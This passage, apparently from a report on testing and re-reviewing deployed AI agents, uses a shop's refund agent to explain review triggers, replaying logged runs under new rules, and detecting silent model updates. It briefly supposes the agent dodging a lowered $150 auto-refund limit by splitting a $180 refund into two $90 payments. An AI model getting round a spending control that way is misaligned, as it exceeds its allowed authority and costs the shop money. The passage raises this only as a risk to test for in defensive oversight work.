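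Changes in the agent's circumstances also count. Manheim and Homewood use the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, it loses that oversight even though its software hasn't changed.

IMDA lists triggers for a review, including new models or tools, a new business setting, worse performance and new regulation. It scales the review to the risk, so a small prompt change may need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full review. The shop should be careful with small prompt changes, because they can alter how an agent treats a whole class of customers. Rerunning the planted violations after every change would take little effort.

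Existing logs can reduce the amount of new testing needed. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, replay logged runs under a proposed new rule to find where the old and new rules first differ. Suppose the shop lowers the automatic limit from $200 to $150. For refunds of $150 or less, the log already contains the outcome, as long as nothing else has changed. For a $180 refund, the log shows that the new rule would block the automatic payment, but not what the agent would do next. The agent might ask the manager or try two payments of $90.

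In one experiment, researchers could not determine from 7,200 logged runs whether to adopt either of two rules that refused risky actions and let the agent try again. They then restarted only the blocked runs from saved copies of the system and reached the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. To use this method, a company must save those copies in advance and log the point at which any harm occurred.

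The replay fails if something has changed without the shop's knowledge, for example if a supplier has updated a model but kept its name. The shop can ask its supplier for a fixed version and rerun a standard set of cases every week to detect unannounced changes.

New permissions need the same treatment. If the shop lets its refund agent issue store credit, credit should start at the proposal stage. Refunds also need a partial retest, because a customer could now get $170 as a refund and another $170 as credit.
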